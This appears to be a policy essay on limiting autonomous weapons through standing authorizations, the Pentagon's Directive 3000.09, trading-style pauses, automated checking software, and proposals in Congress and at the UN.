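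Limits on area and duration also contain unforeseen errors. If these limits function, a drone can't attack the wrong ship 100 kilometers away or three days later, even if signers don't know why it might make that mistake. Limits on target class and permitted harm depend much more on correct predictions by the software. Signers who know little about how a system will behave should therefore keep the number, area and duration small, and increase them only after gaining experience.

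Some authorizations should fail this test, such as one that lets a weapon search a city for people who look like fighters. The signers cannot reliably list the situations in which the weapon will confuse a civilian with a fighter. Making the search area smaller reduces the number of possible victims, but the signers still cannot list those situations. Speed is also less necessary here than in missile defense, so a person should approve each target.

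### The Pentagon's current rules

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate or require a person to approve every target.

Public statements can make the rule sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that the weapon waits for a person to approve the target, but the directive clearly allows some weapons to engage targets without that approval.

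Autonomous weapons normally need two senior reviews, one before formal development and another before the military puts them to use. Three officials must approve at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

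Before development, reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and includes plans for realistic tests. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or stop or ask for more instructions. Before use, the reviewers check the test results, training, displays and a final legal review. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithm, mission or type of target later changes substantially.

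These are sensible checks, and the limits on time and area resemble those of a good standing authorization. But the reviewers approve a type of weapon, usually long before a particular mission. The directive sets no general limit on the number of attacks or the harm they may cause, and it does not require each commander's permission to expire. A commander would still need an authorization like the frigate's to set those limits.

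Several kinds of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though they must still meet the directive's general requirements for testing and human judgment. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and non-lethal weapons that use means such as jamming against equipment. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or overwhelming attacks by shooting at equipment are also exempt. Exempting these defensive systems saves no time in combat, since the review takes place before anyone uses the weapon. The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases are reasons to examine such systems closely before use, even if they should fire quickly afterwards.

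The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. Even with a waiver, the military must obey the law of war and the general rule on human judgment, but the directive does not say how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to review the decision later. A wartime waiver might be reasonable if it expired after 90 days and the usual reviewers examined the weapon in the meantime.

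Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice and, with no public cases, cannot tell whether it is strict or merely unused. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Perhaps no weapon qualified, or officials had granted waivers. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), saw the lack of attempts as evidence of how demanding the review was. After the policy changed in 2023, officials declined to name any weapons under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

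The directive also leaves a gap because it covers weapon systems but not the software that chooses which targets an officer sees, which can shape an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. That would bring targeting software under closer review, but it could also make the review unmanageably broad, since the chain includes databases and communications used for many other purposes. A narrower rule could cover any software that ranks or recommends targets for lethal attack.

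The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed it on 5 June, which made the deadline 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Yearly reviews make sense because the technology changes quickly. The memorandum calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous oversight, so whether the update improves safety depends on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

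### Five seconds on the stock market

Financial markets offer some evidence that very short pauses can help even when machines do most of the trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes. A mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price or time. These contracts let investors bet on the future value of shares. High-speed trading programs bought many of them and quickly resold them, often to each other.

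In 14 seconds, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, because they were passing the contracts around as the price dropped. Then, at 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. US regulators later found that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

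This result comes from one event, with no comparison showing what would have happened without the pause. Many individual stocks also kept falling after the pause, and some changed hands for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Pauses can even cause a rush to sell. In January 2016 China introduced rules that stopped trading after large falls, then suspended them within a week because they seemed to encourage investors to sell before the next halt.

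The pause in Chicago was useful because the exchange stopped everyone at once, so no trader had to worry that a rival would keep selling during those five seconds. No comparable authority has power over both sides in a war, and a side that pauses alone may lose its weapons while the other keeps firing. Nobody can cancel a strike afterwards either. Governments can set up hotlines and agree on rules to prevent incidents, but these depend on people choosing to use them, usually over minutes or hours.

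A force can still pause its own attacks while continuing to defend itself. For example, if a group of drones has fired much more often than its operators expected, it could stop attacking for 30 seconds but keep intercepting missiles. That would leave the force less exposed than a complete halt. The enemy might still learn to trigger the pause with cheap decoys, so the firing limits that trigger it should vary, and a red team should test them. The market evidence supports trying such pauses, but it doesn't show that five seconds is the right length for a weapon.

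### Software that checks the software

If people are too slow to check a proposed attack, another program can do it. In less than a second, this automated critic could compare the target with airline routes, civilian transponder signals and a list of protected buildings. It could then let the attack proceed or hold it for a person to review.

Since 2014, some US F-16s have carried automated safety software that briefly takes control from the pilot if the jet is about to hit the ground. The Air Force and its partners credit it with saving more than ten pilots. The software has a narrow job and uses a terrain map, which a disoriented pilot cannot corrupt. Deciding whether a boat is hostile is much harder, and the enemy can manipulate the evidence.

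A critic is most useful when it relies on different information from the targeting software. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrong, and the critic catches 80 percent of errors, leaving four. If ten of the errors come from an outdated database that both programs rely on, the critic misses all ten and two of the others, leaving 12. Even AI models from different companies may use the same database and similar training data. As with language models that write objections, a critic is usually limited by the evidence available to it rather than by how many objections it can produce.

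A critic that wrongly holds 3 percent of the 980 sound recommendations would also send people about 29 false alarms. A small staff can review those over a day, but not while missiles are approaching. An enemy could imitate an airliner's signal to make the critic block defensive fire.

The critic should therefore have different powers for different attacks. For a planned strike, any conflict with the no-strike list should stop the order until a person resolves it. For an incoming missile, the critic might stop the shot only if strong evidence showed that the object was a crewed aircraft. In both cases it should be able to stop an attack but never approve one that exceeds the standing authorization.

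Software may be more useful before a fight than during it, because it can run thousands of simulated encounters and show the signers which combinations cause mistakes. If 10,000 realistic simulations produced no wrongful attacks, the true rate would probably be below about 0.03 percent for encounters like those simulated. The rate could be higher in others, because the simulator may leave out a decoy, weather condition or enemy program that causes mistakes. The red team should keep looking for such cases, and commanders should add them to the next set of tests.

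### Proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to its annual defense bill. The proposal would write Directive 3000.09 into law so that the Pentagon could not weaken the directive on its own, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against the bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war in Iran.

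Putting the rules in law would make them more stable. But if Congress copies the directive's phrase about "appropriate" human judgment without defining it, weapons that choose their own targets would remain legal and officials would still decide how much judgment is enough. Professor Zaza Tsotniashvili, quoted by Small Wars Journal, warns that the measure could preserve the appearance of human control while actual control erodes.

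NOTUS reports that the committee's bill would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, and from using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, is not very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks it would be useful for Congress to require that people make decisions about force.

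Separate Senate bills, as Just Security describes them, are more specific. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or unusual outputs to people for review. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and let operators switch systems off. These measures would make standing authorizations safer by giving signers better evidence and operators a way to intervene.

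If Slotkin's test counts only errors per attack, it could overlook a rise in total errors. Suppose people make a mistake in 2 percent of 100 attacks and a machine in 1 percent of 1,000. The machine's error rate is half as high, but it hits ten wrong targets instead of two. A standing authorization would limit the total by capping the number of attacks. Gillibrand's proposal could miss errors that a machine does not flag as uncertain. The Patriot, for example, might not have flagged the Tornado, because the jet met its criteria for a missile. Random checks of confident outputs would help find such errors.

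The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of countries and organizations want international rules on autonomous weapons or a ban. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on these weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

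The International Committee of the Red Cross has made the proposal closest to a standing authorization. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and require that people supervise the weapon and be able to turn it off. It would also restrict their use to places without civilians, which would be difficult for a ship in a busy strait. The ban on targeting people fits the evidence well, because decisions to target people have the least need for speed and require the hardest judgment.

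Countries have negotiated for years over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A majority could write a treaty outside the convention, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

A treaty could reduce the disadvantage of delays by applying them to both sides, as the exchange did for traders in Chicago. Compliance would be much harder to check than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors cannot see from outside whether a drone waits five seconds before firing, and a government could change the software after they leave. Countries could more easily verify limits on visible things, such as where ships carry certain weapons. They could also agree to report accidents quickly. Until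 they have a stronger agreement, each military has to set limits that protect people even when its opponent does not follow them.
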